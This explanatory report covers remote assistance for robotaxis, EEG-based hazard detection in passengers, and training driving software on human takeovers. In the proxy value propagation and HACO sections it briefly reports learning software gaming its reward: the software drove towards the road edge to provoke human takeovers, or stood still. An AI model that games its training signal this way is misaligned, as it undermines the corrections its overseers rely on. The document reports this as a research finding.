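Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, one piece of information for the whole fleet replaces thousands of separate confirmations. This should work for power cuts, but it also removes a human check that might occasionally have caught a mistake. It doesn't help with other kinds of regional events for which nobody has written an update.

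Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes a more general approach. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Taking cars out of service is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it works even when nobody knows why the requests are coming in. But it has to start early, while the cars can still get to a parking place.

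### Slow connections

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the companies' figures, which are one-way. The last column gives the distance a car covers at 50 km/h during a signal's round trip. A dash means no figure is available.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | Distance during a round trip |
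|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 2.8–3.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – | 4.2 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – | 6.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 5.6 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – | 5.3 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – | – |

These delays are serious for remote driving because the operator sees where the car was a moment ago, and the response takes another moment to reach it. If a pedestrian steps out and the operator takes one second to brake, a 300-millisecond round trip increases the distance travelled before braking from about 14 metres to 18. Steering is even harder, because the operator is correcting a drift that has already changed and can easily overcorrect. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a latency of just 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, the limit for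 Tesla's staff, a car moves only 1.3 metres in that time, so the low speed removes much of the risk.

Delay matters much less for advice. The answer to whether a white shape is a truck on its side won't change in half a second, and the car keeps braking for anything it detects in the meantime. Even the half-second round trip to Waymo's overseas centres would add less than 2 per cent to the 28 seconds that labelling an obstacle took in the study by Nick and colleagues.

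Waymo and the senator's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says the network route matters more, noting that its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The senator's office replies that the overseas centres' latency is two-thirds higher. Both are right, but an extra tenth of a second matters little when the system already waits seconds for a person to think. The office also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote *assistance* dangerous.

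For advice, the age of the whole answer matters more, from the moment the camera recorded the scene to the moment the car acts. Suppose an agent takes eight seconds to confirm, correctly, that a bus has its signals off. The driver could have switched them on in the meantime. A car can guard against this by discarding old answers or by checking the scene again before it moves, but checking again fails if its software couldn't interpret the signals in the first place.

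### When stopping is the hazard

If the connection fails completely, the vehicle has to operate without remote help. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's cars carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Interiano says Aurora's trucks will, for example, pull safely off the freeway when nobody answers. Waymo can also transfer work to another centre if one goes down.

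The senator's office takes these designs as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human help. The companies reply that their vehicles can reach a safe stop without it. The companies' argument is stronger in normal conditions, since a parked car with no connection endangers hardly anyone, but it assumes that the car can find somewhere to park.

A car that stops in a live lane of a fast road risks being hit from behind, and one that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's fire and transport officials had reported dozens of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic before California approved the commercial service in 2023. Because stopping in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition, Smith has spent four years arguing for a minimum standard. He suggests that a car should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a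 human driver wouldn't.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote worker confirms the move, although the alert reaches staff in about a tenth of a second. Moving without confirmation makes sense if the connection is down, but the software then has to check on its own that nobody is under the car.

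In the worst case, these problems happen together. An earthquake could darken the traffic lights, block streets and knock out the mobile network at once, so cars would lose remote help when they needed it most. If every car then stopped where it was, which is a safe fallback for one car, together they would block the roads that rescuers need. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

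### Rules for remote staff

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that practices vary between companies. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a local driver's licence, although the team that handles collisions and other complex emergencies is entirely in the United States. The other six companies use only US staff, all with US licences except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's do just under seven hours of active work. The agent who got the school bus question wrong was in Michigan, though it is still reasonable to worry about agents with foreign licences answering questions about local law.

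No federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States. The national regulator collects crash reports, investigates defects and can press for a recall, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Zoox is an exception because its robotaxis operate under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. The industry also published a voluntary best practice in 2023. Aurora says it follows this practice, and TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to document a safety case for their vehicles. That requirement could cover remote help, but it would not itself limit latency or set a minimum number of staff.

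California goes further in overseeing remote staff. Zoox says its training follows state requirements for them, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. After the power cut, the department told Insurance Journal that it was drafting rules to make remote drivers meet high standards of "safety, accountability and responsiveness". From July 2026, a separate state law, AB 1777, requires driverless cars to have a voice link that lets emergency workers reach a remote operator.

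Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists the changes as licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Emergency response plans address the San Francisco problem more directly than the Austin one.

UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, focuses on the manufacturer, requiring a safety management system, a safety case and reports on how vehicles perform in service. Countries will still need their own rules on who may work in an operations centre.

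Germany has had such rules for longer. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the radio link to the supervisor breaks, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance set demanding qualifications for supervisors, including an engineering or technician's background. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads under a separate five-year trial.

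Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys that have no responsible driver on board. The duty to detect covers problems the vehicle has missed, which American companies say their remote staff have no duty to notice. The government has been aiming to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised Britain to ban remote driving from abroad, because its courts and police would struggle to hold a driver in another country to account.

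## Reading danger from a passenger's brain and body

Remote staff look at the road only after a car requests help, but a passenger may already be looking at it. When a passenger sees an overturned truck ahead, their brain reacts within a few tenths of a second, before they can speak or reach for a button. Detecting that reaction could warn the car even when its software has missed the truck and registered no uncertainty.

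The brain's reaction to danger changes the voltage on the scalp by only a few millionths of a volt, so a blink or a turn of the head can easily mask it.

### From electrodes to a warning

The Tsinghua University group that made the case for passengers as extra "sensors" has built and tested most of such a system. In the version by Yang and colleagues, it would work like this:

1. A cap with 64 electrodes records the voltage on the passenger's scalp 1,000 times a second. Conductive paste improves the contact with the skin.
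2. Software cleans the signal. It removes frequencies below 0.5 and above 50 hertz, fills in faulty electrodes from the ones around them, and suppresses traces of blinks and muscle movements.
3. The software cuts out a short window of the recording.
4. A neural network, trained on windows that the researchers have labelled, decides whether this one contains a reaction to danger.
5. If it does, the system warns the car, which can then respond.

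The researchers tested every step of their system except the last, in which the car sounds an alarm or takes action. Their diagram labels this step "not studied in this work". The study therefore can't show whether a car that received the signal would have fewer crashes.

The network is meant to detect two reactions. As the car approaches another road user, activity increases at the front of the passenger's head, which the researchers interpret as growing alertness. If the other road user then does something dangerous, a positive swing in voltage appears further back, typically about 300 milliseconds later. Psychologists call this swing the P300 and associate it with unexpected, significant events. In their 2024 preprint, Tan and colleagues report that the delay ranged from 100 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the person and the event.

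These patterns are clear only in averages over many similar events, because a single recording is too noisy. But a warning system has to recognise the reaction from a single event.

### Forty-five hours of simulated traffic

Fifteen people aged 22 to 42 sat in a driving simulator and watched videos of traffic seen from inside a car. Each person was due to attend four sessions on different days and watch 16 clips of about 15 minutes. The researchers collected 45 hours of recordings, and the data from 11 people were usable.

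One of 14 scenarios occurred every 40 to 60 seconds. A pedestrian on the left or right crossed the road or stayed put. A car in the next lane cut in at a short or longer distance, or stayed in its lane. The car ahead pulled out of the lane, with or without emergency braking.

The researchers gave every window two labels, one for each task. *Risk prediction* means recognising that another road user is close enough to become a hazard. *Danger identification* means recognising that a hazard has begun.

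| Situation | Example | Risk prediction | Danger identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No other road user nearby | Not risky | Not dangerous |
| Low risk | A pedestrian stands at the roadside | Risky | Not dangerous |
| High risk | The pedestrian steps into the road | Risky | Dangerous |

Under this scheme, every dangerous situation is also risky. To predict risk, the network used the recording from 2 to 0.5 seconds before the event, which excluded the passenger's reaction to the event. To identify danger, it used the recording from 0.2 seconds before the event to 1 second after it, combined with what it had extracted from the earlier window.

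The results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hazards detected and the percentage of safe moments correctly identified as safe. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Who and when | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | People in the training data, same sessions | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | People in the training data, same sessions | 85.0% |
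| Danger identification | People in the training data, on a new day | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | People who were not in the training data | 64.9% |

The two highest scores come from networks trained separately for each person, with training and test windows drawn from the same four sessions. Performance dropped when the researchers trained on three sessions and tested on the fourth, even though the people and equipment were the same. It dropped much further for new people, and a robotaxi's next passenger is usually new. If the errors were evenly split, a score of 64.9 per cent would mean missing about a third of the dangers and raising a false alarm in about a third of the windows without danger.

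The risk-prediction score is less impressive than it looks, because "risky" only means that another road user is nearby. The network mostly had to distinguish approaching a pedestrian or car from driving on an emptier stretch of road, which a car's own sensors can normally do. A reaction in the passenger's brain would be interesting when the car has detected no objects.

In the preprint, Tan and colleagues used the same participants but scored only the ten pedestrian and cut-in scenarios, and they didn't test on new people or on a separate day. For risk prediction, an older statistical method scored 96.2 per cent and their neural network 93.9 per cent. For danger identification, the network detected 90.3 per cent of the dangers and raised false alarms in 20.3 per cent of the other windows, giving a balanced accuracy of 85.0 per cent. The 2026 paper has the same headline figure, but that figure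 includes the scenarios with a car ahead. Emergency braking was the hardest kind of event for the network, at 77.8 per cent.

### Ordinary hazards at known times

Neither paper reports choosing its scenarios because a driving algorithm had failed on them, so these experiments with common hazards don't show that passengers react to hazards that software misses.

An overturned truck might be a harder case for this method than a pedestrian stepping out, because the pedestrian starts moving at a definite moment, which the P300 follows, while the truck only grows slowly in the windscreen. Yang and colleagues found later or weaker reactions to events involving the car ahead, and suggest that passengers had no clear trigger to react to. They also say that their scheme covers interactions between road users and leaves out hazards such as damaged road surfaces and blocked views.

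The researchers also knew when each simulated event began and cut their windows to fit. A real car wouldn't have that information, so the system would have to classify a moving window continuously, without knowing whether an event had started. That could make the reaction harder to recognise, and it would create many more opportunities for false alarms.

The participants also had to press a key when they heard a certain sound or saw danger, mainly to keep them attentive. Preparing to press a key produces its own brain activity, some of which could fall within the window for danger identification. A passenger dozing in a robotaxi wouldn't produce this activity. Neither paper compares the network with the key presses, so we can't tell how much better the brain signal was than a button press.

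### One real alarm in 180

About 30 per cent of the windows in the main test were dangerous, far more than on a real journey. Suppose that one window in 1,000 is dangerous and that the system has 85 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity. The formula used earlier for the car's own requests then gives:

share of alarms that are real = (0.001 × 0.85) / (0.001 × 0.85 + 0.999 × 0.15) = 0.56 per cent

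That's about 1 alarm in 180. The table repeats the calculation for the other scores, again assuming that sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Real alarms if 30% of windows are dangerous | Real alarms if 1 window in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% (same sessions) | 71% | 1 in 180 |
| 77.0% (new day) | 59% | 1 in 300 |
| 64.9% (new people) | 44% | 1 in 540 |

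The system identifies danger in windows of 1.2 seconds, so an hour contains 3,000 windows if they don't overlap. If three of them were dangerous, that would be one every 20 minutes, which is probably too many for a well-driven robotaxi. Even if the system classified 85 per cent of the safe windows correctly, it would raise about 450 false alarms in that hour, or one every eight seconds.

For half the alarms to be real, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 15 in 100 safe windows to about 1 in 1,200. Better networks would help, but many things besides traffic, such as a loud noise or a surprising phone message, can also produce a P300.

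Even if the system required a reaction from two passengers and their false alarms were independent, only about 1 alarm in 32 would be real. The share would probably be lower in practice, because two people in the same car react to the same noises and jokes, so their false alarms would often coincide.

### Drivers who are about to brake

Research on drivers has gone further than research on passengers and includes a test in a real car. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews a 2011 experiment by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Eighteen people in a simulator drove 20 metres behind another car at 100 km/h. Sometimes the car ahead braked hard, and they had to do the same to avoid a crash.

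The researchers recorded EEG, leg muscle activity, and pedal movements. A system that used the brain and muscle signals could detect an emergency stop about 130 milliseconds earlier than one that waited for the pedals to move. At 100 km/h, this would shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres, which could prevent a crash. The team later found similar brain signals in 20 people driving a real car on a test track.

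Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, tested ten people using a headset with only eight channels. They detected the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before the braking, with 91 per cent accuracy. The same objection about rare events applies to that figure.

These results don't carry over directly to passengers. A driver about to brake produces signals from preparing the movement as well as from seeing the danger. The car ahead also flashed its brake lights, and the flash itself triggers a response in the visual part of the brain. A passenger looking at an overturned truck might produce neither the movement signals nor the response to the flash.

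Even with drivers, acting on an intention has a drawback. Blankertz and colleagues point out that people sometimes cancel a movement after their brain has begun to prepare it. A driver might prepare to brake, then notice a gap and swerve instead, but a car responding to the brain signal would already be braking. According to *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, the earlier studies also left out stress, workload and fatigue, all of which can affect or delay a driver's braking.

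### When the machine does something unexpected

Another approach is to detect the brain's reaction to the machine's behaviour instead of to the hazard. People who watch a machine make a mistake show a characteristic brain response called an *error-related potential*. *Errare machinale est*, a review of this research, lists examples from people watching robotic arms, mobile robots and a simulated intelligent car. This approach could work better for the overturned truck, because the passenger may see the truck from far away without alarm, then react when the car fails to slow down.

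Bertheau and Herrmann (2025) tested 33 people in *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*. In each of 200 trials, a simulated car stopped before a left turn across oncoming traffic, and the participant said whether they would go through the next gap. The car then did what the participant had chosen in half the trials and the opposite in the other half. When it did the opposite, the EEG showed a larger negative swing between 251 and 431 milliseconds later.

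The effect showed up in averages over roughly 100 trials of each type per person. The researchers didn't try to recognise it in single trials, as a warning system would have to, and the simulated car never crashed. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reports a related experiment with 34 people, whose brain responses were stronger when a supposed AI chose differently from them in a moral dilemma about an unavoidable accident.

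A more basic problem is that passengers can disagree with the car when there is no danger. In about 70 per cent of the left-turn mismatches, the car was more cautious than the participant, waiting when they would have gone. If a real car treated every reaction to a mismatch as a warning, it might become more cautious still and annoy the passenger even more. The system would need to consider what the car had just done and ignore reactions to waiting.

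Some researchers have connected these signals to a machine's actions. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, a person watched a Baxter robot sort objects, and the robot immediately changed its choice if the system detected an error response. *Wearable EEG electronics for a Brain–AI Closed-Loop System* (Shin, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) describes an earbud-like device with tattoo-like electrodes. The AI keeps or corrects its decision depending on the wearer's response, and the demonstrations included autonomous driving. The connection is therefore technically possible, but a mistaken correction could do far more harm in a car on a motorway than in a robot sorting objects.

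### Pulse, skin and gaze

Pulse and skin sensors are much easier to wear than an EEG cap, and a watch can measure both signals, but the signals are slower. Sweating changes how well the skin conducts electricity, typically starting one to three seconds after a startling event. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 42 metres in that time. At 70 beats a minute, a heart beats once every 0.86 seconds, so a system needs several seconds to establish that the pulse has changed. These signals could show that a passenger has become tense over the last minute, but they are poorly suited to warning of a collision two seconds away.

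Gaze is faster, and it shows where the passenger is looking, which the Tsinghua system does not. A camera could show that someone has been staring at a spot where the car has detected nothing. But people also stare at sunsets and shop windows, so gaze alone would be a weak sign of danger.

Palatinus, Volosin and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies*, recorded gaze and EEG together in a real Tesla at a Hungarian airport. Thirty-eight passengers rode along a runway and a service road, once with a professional driver steering and once in self-driving mode, for two to three minutes each time. In self-driving mode, their eye movements were less variable, and their EEG suggested less positive feelings but no difference in arousal.

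The ride in self-driving mode always came second, so familiarity with the route might explain part of the difference. Nothing dangerous happened on the runway, so the study didn't test whether either signal can reveal a hazard. It is more informative about the equipment. Although the researchers had asked passengers to move as little as possible, they still excluded four-second stretches of EEG with very large voltage swings, which typically come from movement or blinking.

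Tan and colleagues consider EEG insufficient by itself and want to combine it with muscle signals and measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. Yang and colleagues add eye tracking, head movement and variations in heart rate. Combining signals should reduce false alarms, unless the same noise or movement affects all of them.

### What a car could do with the signal

Braking hard at every alarm would be too dangerous because 179 in 180 are false. Slowing down a little or leaving a larger gap would be safer, but at one alarm every eight seconds, a car that drove cautiously for five seconds after each would do so for almost half the journey.

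A better use of the alarm would be to make the software recheck the sensor data and weigh the alarm as additional evidence. At 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity, an alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Suppose the detector gives a pale shape a 20 per cent probability of being a solid object, or odds of 1 to 4. An alarm would raise that probability to 59 per cent, easily enough to justify slowing down. If the passenger was not in the training data, it would rise only to 32 per cent.

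Combining a passenger's alarm signal with the software's own estimate works well when the software is already in doubt, but helps much less when the software is confidently wrong. If the software puts the probability of a hazard at 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to about 1 in 1,800, and the car will probably drive on. Yet these confident mistakes are what make a passenger's help attractive. Developers could give alarms more weight, but that would also increase the effect of false alarms.

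The car shouldn't treat a passenger's lack of alarm as evidence of safety. If it did, the same arithmetic would reduce the 20 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the car might dismiss a real object because the passenger was asleep.

The least risky use is to flag recordings for later review. The car would drive as usual and save the few seconds around each alarm, so that developers could check whether its software had missed something. A false alarm would take up only storage and a reviewer's time. But at 30 seconds a clip, reviewing 180 clips to find one real hazard would take an hour and a half, and the car may well have handled that hazard correctly.

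### Sleeping passengers and empty cars

People use driverless cars partly so that they don't have to look at the road. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Austin logged 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Those calls were only for passengers whom remote staff couldn't wake. In Los Angeles, firefighters woke one man nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

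Passengers who are awake may be reading or talking. Participants in the Tsinghua experiment had been told to watch the road and saw an event about once a minute, but their reactions to repeated events still weakened as the sessions went on. A regular robotaxi passenger might ride for months without seeing one.

Some driverless vehicles, such as Aurora's trucks or the Waymo car that passed the Austin school bus, have no passengers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robotaxi has a passenger for half its mileage, that the passenger is looking at the road a quarter of the time, and that the system recognises 65 per cent of their reactions. The system would catch 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.65, or about 8 per cent, of the hazards the software misses, even if every passenger agreed to wear the equipment.

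Few people would wear a cap with 64 electrodes and have paste in their hair for a ten-minute ride. Smaller devices exist, but Yang and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how reliable portable and dry electrodes are for this purpose. They also expect vibration, head movements and electrical interference in a moving car to weaken the signal, especially for risk prediction, which relies on subtler brain activity.

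Differences between people might be easier to handle in a private car. Its owner could record several hours of training data, as the Tsinghua participants did, and the system could keep adjusting to them each day. A robotaxi company would have to ask each new customer to do the same, or accept something closer to the 64.9 per cent.

Privacy is another obstacle. Robotaxi companies already watch passengers through cabin cameras, which doesn't always benefit the passengers. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that EEG may contain sensitive information about a person's thoughts and emotions, and they call for informed consent, secure storage, controlled access and openness about how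 companies use the data.

A car could reduce the privacy risk by analysing the signal on board and deleting the recording within seconds, keeping only the alarm. The alarm would be enough to prompt the car to check the road again. Marking clips for training is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the company would have to store a record of when a passenger was frightened. After a crash, investigators or lawyers might want that record to find out whether the passenger noticed the danger before the car detected it.

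## Using human corrections to train the system

A person who notices a mistake too late to prevent it can still help the next version of the software avoid it. Developers can study a recording of the mistake afterwards and train the software on it, so one correction can change how thousands of cars behave.

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so developers must find the few moments worth training on. Interventions are an easy way to find them, since each one shows where a person judged that the machine was doing something wrong.

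### Driving by the network's picture

Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022), in *A-Eye*, built a simulator in which two people share one car. A neural network labels every pixel of the camera image as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. One person drives while seeing only this labelled image. The other sees the normal scene and can override the first driver with a second steering wheel and pedals. If the network fails to label a pedestrian, the first driver may head straight for them, and the second has to step in.

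Because a human does the planning, an intervention usually indicates a fault in perception, but not always. For example, boredom was one of the four labels operators could give an intervention.

To collect mistakes quickly, the researchers stopped the network's training early, and the second driver then intervened every 3.34 km on average. They selected 50 interventions involving pedestrians and saved the three seconds before each one at ten frames a second. These 1,500 frames replaced an equal number of the 5,100 frames in the original training set.

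The new frames also contained more pedestrians, which alone could have improved the results. The researchers therefore made a third training set with about as many pedestrian pixels per scene, but without the interventions. They fully trained a network on each set and scored how well it marked pedestrians. The score is the area where the network's marking and the real pedestrian overlap, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect marking scores 1.

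| Training data | Pedestrian score, critical scenes | Pedestrian score, ordinary scenes | Average distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 0.460 | 0.494 | 7.7 km |
| More pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 7.5 km |
| Scenes from interventions | 0.568 | 0.538 | 13.8 km |

In critical scenes, the intervention frames raised the pedestrian score by 0.108, but adding ordinary pedestrians alone raised it by 0.080. Human selection therefore accounts for about 0.028 of the gain, and it lowered the score by 0.020 on ordinary scenes. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.19 per cent and no benefit from extra pedestrians alone, but these results match the average over all object types, not the pedestrian score.

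The longer distance between interventions could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only 11 interventions with the new network and 13 with the original. The two drivers didn't know which network they were using, which makes bias less likely. The experiment is modest evidence that people can pick out useful training scenes.

### What the software learns from a correction

Driving software often learns by imitating recordings of good drivers. Good drivers seldom drift towards a kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error can then take the car into a situation the software never trained on, where the software makes a bigger error. A method called DAgger addresses this by having an expert show what to do in the situations the software gets itself into. A supervisor who takes over provides the same kind of example.

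*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records the situation, the software's action, the human's action and the type of intervention. In one example, the software's steering command was −0.16 and the human's was −0.34. Training reduces the squared difference between the two commands, which here is 0.18², or about 0.03. In a simulator, the method raised the driving scores of three existing systems by 32 to 47 per cent.

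The intervention can also serve as a penalty. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier robotics method, RLIF, that gives the software a negative reward when a person steps in. RLIF doesn't assume that the person then acts almost perfectly, which is useful if people are better at spotting trouble than at getting out of it. In *TakeAD* (2025), the software first imitates the corrections, then learns to prefer them to its own rejected actions.

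### Proxy value propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both the human's action and the action it replaced. Their software learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how good action *a* is in situation *s*, and drives by choosing the action with the highest value. Training works like this:

1. The software drives while a person watches. If nobody intervenes, it stores the situation, its action and the next situation.
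2. When the person takes over, it also stores the human's action, *a*ₕ, next to the one it would have taken, *a*ₙ.
3. It adjusts *Q* so that the human's action is worth +1 and its own rejected action −1.
4. It spreads these values to the situations in which nobody intervened.

The adjustments make the following sum as small as possible, on average over the stored data:

[*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1]² + [*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1]² + [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]²

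The first two terms apply only to interventions. Suppose the software would continue straight towards a stopped truck, but the human steers left. If *Q* is 0.4 for going straight and 0.1 for steering left, the two terms add up to 0.81 + 1.96 = 2.77. Training reduces this sum by raising *Q* for steering left and lowering it for going straight.

The third term applies to every stored action. It pulls the action's value towards that of the best action in the next situation, *s*′, multiplied by a discount *γ* slightly below 1. If *γ* is 0.99 and the best next action is worth 1, the current action should be worth 0.99. An action ten steps before the correction should be worth about 0.90. Without this term, the share of test drives completed fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

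Rewarding the human's actions and punishing the rejected ones is difficult because this type of learning needs to know what each action led to, and the rejected actions never happened. When the researchers rewarded the human's actions without punishing the rejected ones, the software learned to misbehave so that the human would take over.

A weakness of the formula is that its third term depends only on the best action in the next situation, so driving into trouble can still get a high value if a human has shown a way out. The car therefore learns how to get out of trouble more directly than how to avoid it.

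### Crashes and human effort

Peng and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with a keyboard. The table compares it with two methods that learn by trial and error and two that use human interventions, HG-DAgger and HACO. HG-DAgger imitates the corrections. HACO is a predecessor of proxy value propagation from some of the same researchers.

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Crashes in training | Test drives completed |
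|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (TD3) | 1,000,000 | None | 1,740 | 70% |
| Trial and error (SAC) | 1,000,000 | None | 2,760 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |

Proxy value propagation had far fewer crashes than trial and error mainly because it needed far fewer steps. It had 1.9 crashes per 1,000 steps, about the same as TD3's 1.7. (The comparison is a little unfair, since TD3's average includes many steps late in training, when it presumably drove better.)

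The HACO result shows how much such numbers can vary between experiments. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, reported that HACO completed 83 per cent of its test drives. During training, it crashed about 30 times and the human drove 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. People in that experiment used a steering wheel instead of a keyboard, which may explain part of the difference.

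HACO also shows how software can learn the wrong behaviour. It penalises the software for each intervention according to how much its action differed from the human's. When the researchers removed the penalty, the car drove towards the edge of the road to make the human take over. When they made the penalty equal for every intervention, the car learned to stay where it was. People react late, so the software might already have been correcting itself when they intervened, and it was then penalised for a good action.

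Even the working version drove too cautiously. The human usually corrected the car by slowing it down, so the car learned to drive slowly and to give way too often at junctions.

### Tests with real vehicles

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended proxy value propagation and trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University. The vehicle started with no driving skill, and a person could take over at any time. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten a second, which is nearly three hours, although the paper reports about two. Takeovers fell, then rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route without help. It also drove a second route it hadn't trained on, but the paper doesn't report how often it failed there.

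The largest set of real corrections comes from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers. The research team includes someone from the carmaker Changan. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, including sensor data, the software's plans and the human's driving. In the raw logs, 36 per cent of the problems involved navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent avoiding obstacles.

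Drivers often take over late, and software that copies them learns to react late too. Ren and colleagues therefore move the recorded correction earlier, in steps of half a second. At 50 km/h, each step starts the manoeuvre about seven metres sooner. Some of the shifted paths leave the road, so the researchers also generate variations of the software's own plans. A second network, trained on human driving and on the takeovers, scores all the candidates. A candidate that scores clearly higher than what the car did in the six seconds before the takeover becomes the new training target.

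The original software succeeded in 70.9 per cent of the test scenes. Copying the drivers directly raised this to 75.3 per cent, and the new method raised it to 81.6 per cent, with more than a third fewer failures than the original software. The scenes were computer reconstructions of real recordings, so the result still needs to be confirmed on the road.

Several related studies don't use human corrections. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving model to recognise danger in the second before a takeover, and increased its average time to collision by 11.8 per cent. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) also creates training targets for the moments before a takeover. In *Learning from Mistakes*, the "expert" that takes over is a program with access to the complete state of the simulation, and *TakeAD* uses a similar one. These programs are never distracted as human drivers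 can be, so the results are weak evidence of how well software would learn from real drivers.

### Better driving with the same eyes

Most of these methods improve the car's decisions but leave its perception unchanged. The Tianjin vehicle used existing lidar software to detect obstacles and learned only how to drive around them. Ren and colleagues retrained the planning part of their network and froze everything else. If the frozen part doesn't detect an overturned truck, no number of recordings of drivers swerving around one will fix that. The planner may instead learn to swerve in response to something else in the scene, such as the bend in the road.

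To correct the system's perception, someone has to label the truck in the recording and retrain the object-detection network, as Kowol and colleagues did with pedestrians. Developers can use the takeover to find the relevant part of the recording, as they might use a passenger's brain signal, but labeling the truck is extra work.

### What companies do with their records

In their letters to Senator Markey, the companies write more about keeping records than about training on them. Motional is clearest about training, writing that path plans reviewed by its remote staff can become "high-confidence training data" that reduces the need for help and spreads what one car has learned to the whole fleet. Interiano writes that Aurora records every remote session and reviews the recordings to improve its product. Nuro keeps detailed logs for the same general purpose, and Tesla audits selected sessions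 every week.

May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its staff after a session ends, although it records their screens. When a staff member handles a request badly, the company retrains that person with a simulation of the event. Waymo logs every interaction and trains staff on recordings of real events, but its letter doesn't say whether the company also uses their answers to train the driving software.

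None of the letters includes a measure of how much this contributes. Motional's remote staff now spend a much smaller share of their interactions on stationary obstacles, but the total number of those interactions may have risen. Waymo reports fewer requests per mile but gives no figure. Better sensors, more computing power and ordinary engineering could explain much of the decrease.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

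A correction exists only if somebody noticed the mistake. Peng and colleagues include this in a limit on how often the car does something undesirable during training:

undesirable actions per step ≤ *κ* + *ε* × *ψ*

Here *κ* is the probability that the software does something wrong and the human lets it pass, *ε* is the human's own error rate, and *ψ* is the share of steps the human drives. Suppose *κ* is 1 in 1,000, *ε* is 1 in 100 and *ψ* is 1 in 10. Overlooked software mistakes and the human's own driving errors then each contribute one undesirable action per 1,000 steps. As the software improves and the human drives less, the contribution from the human's driving errors shrinks towards zero, but the overlooked software mistakes remain.

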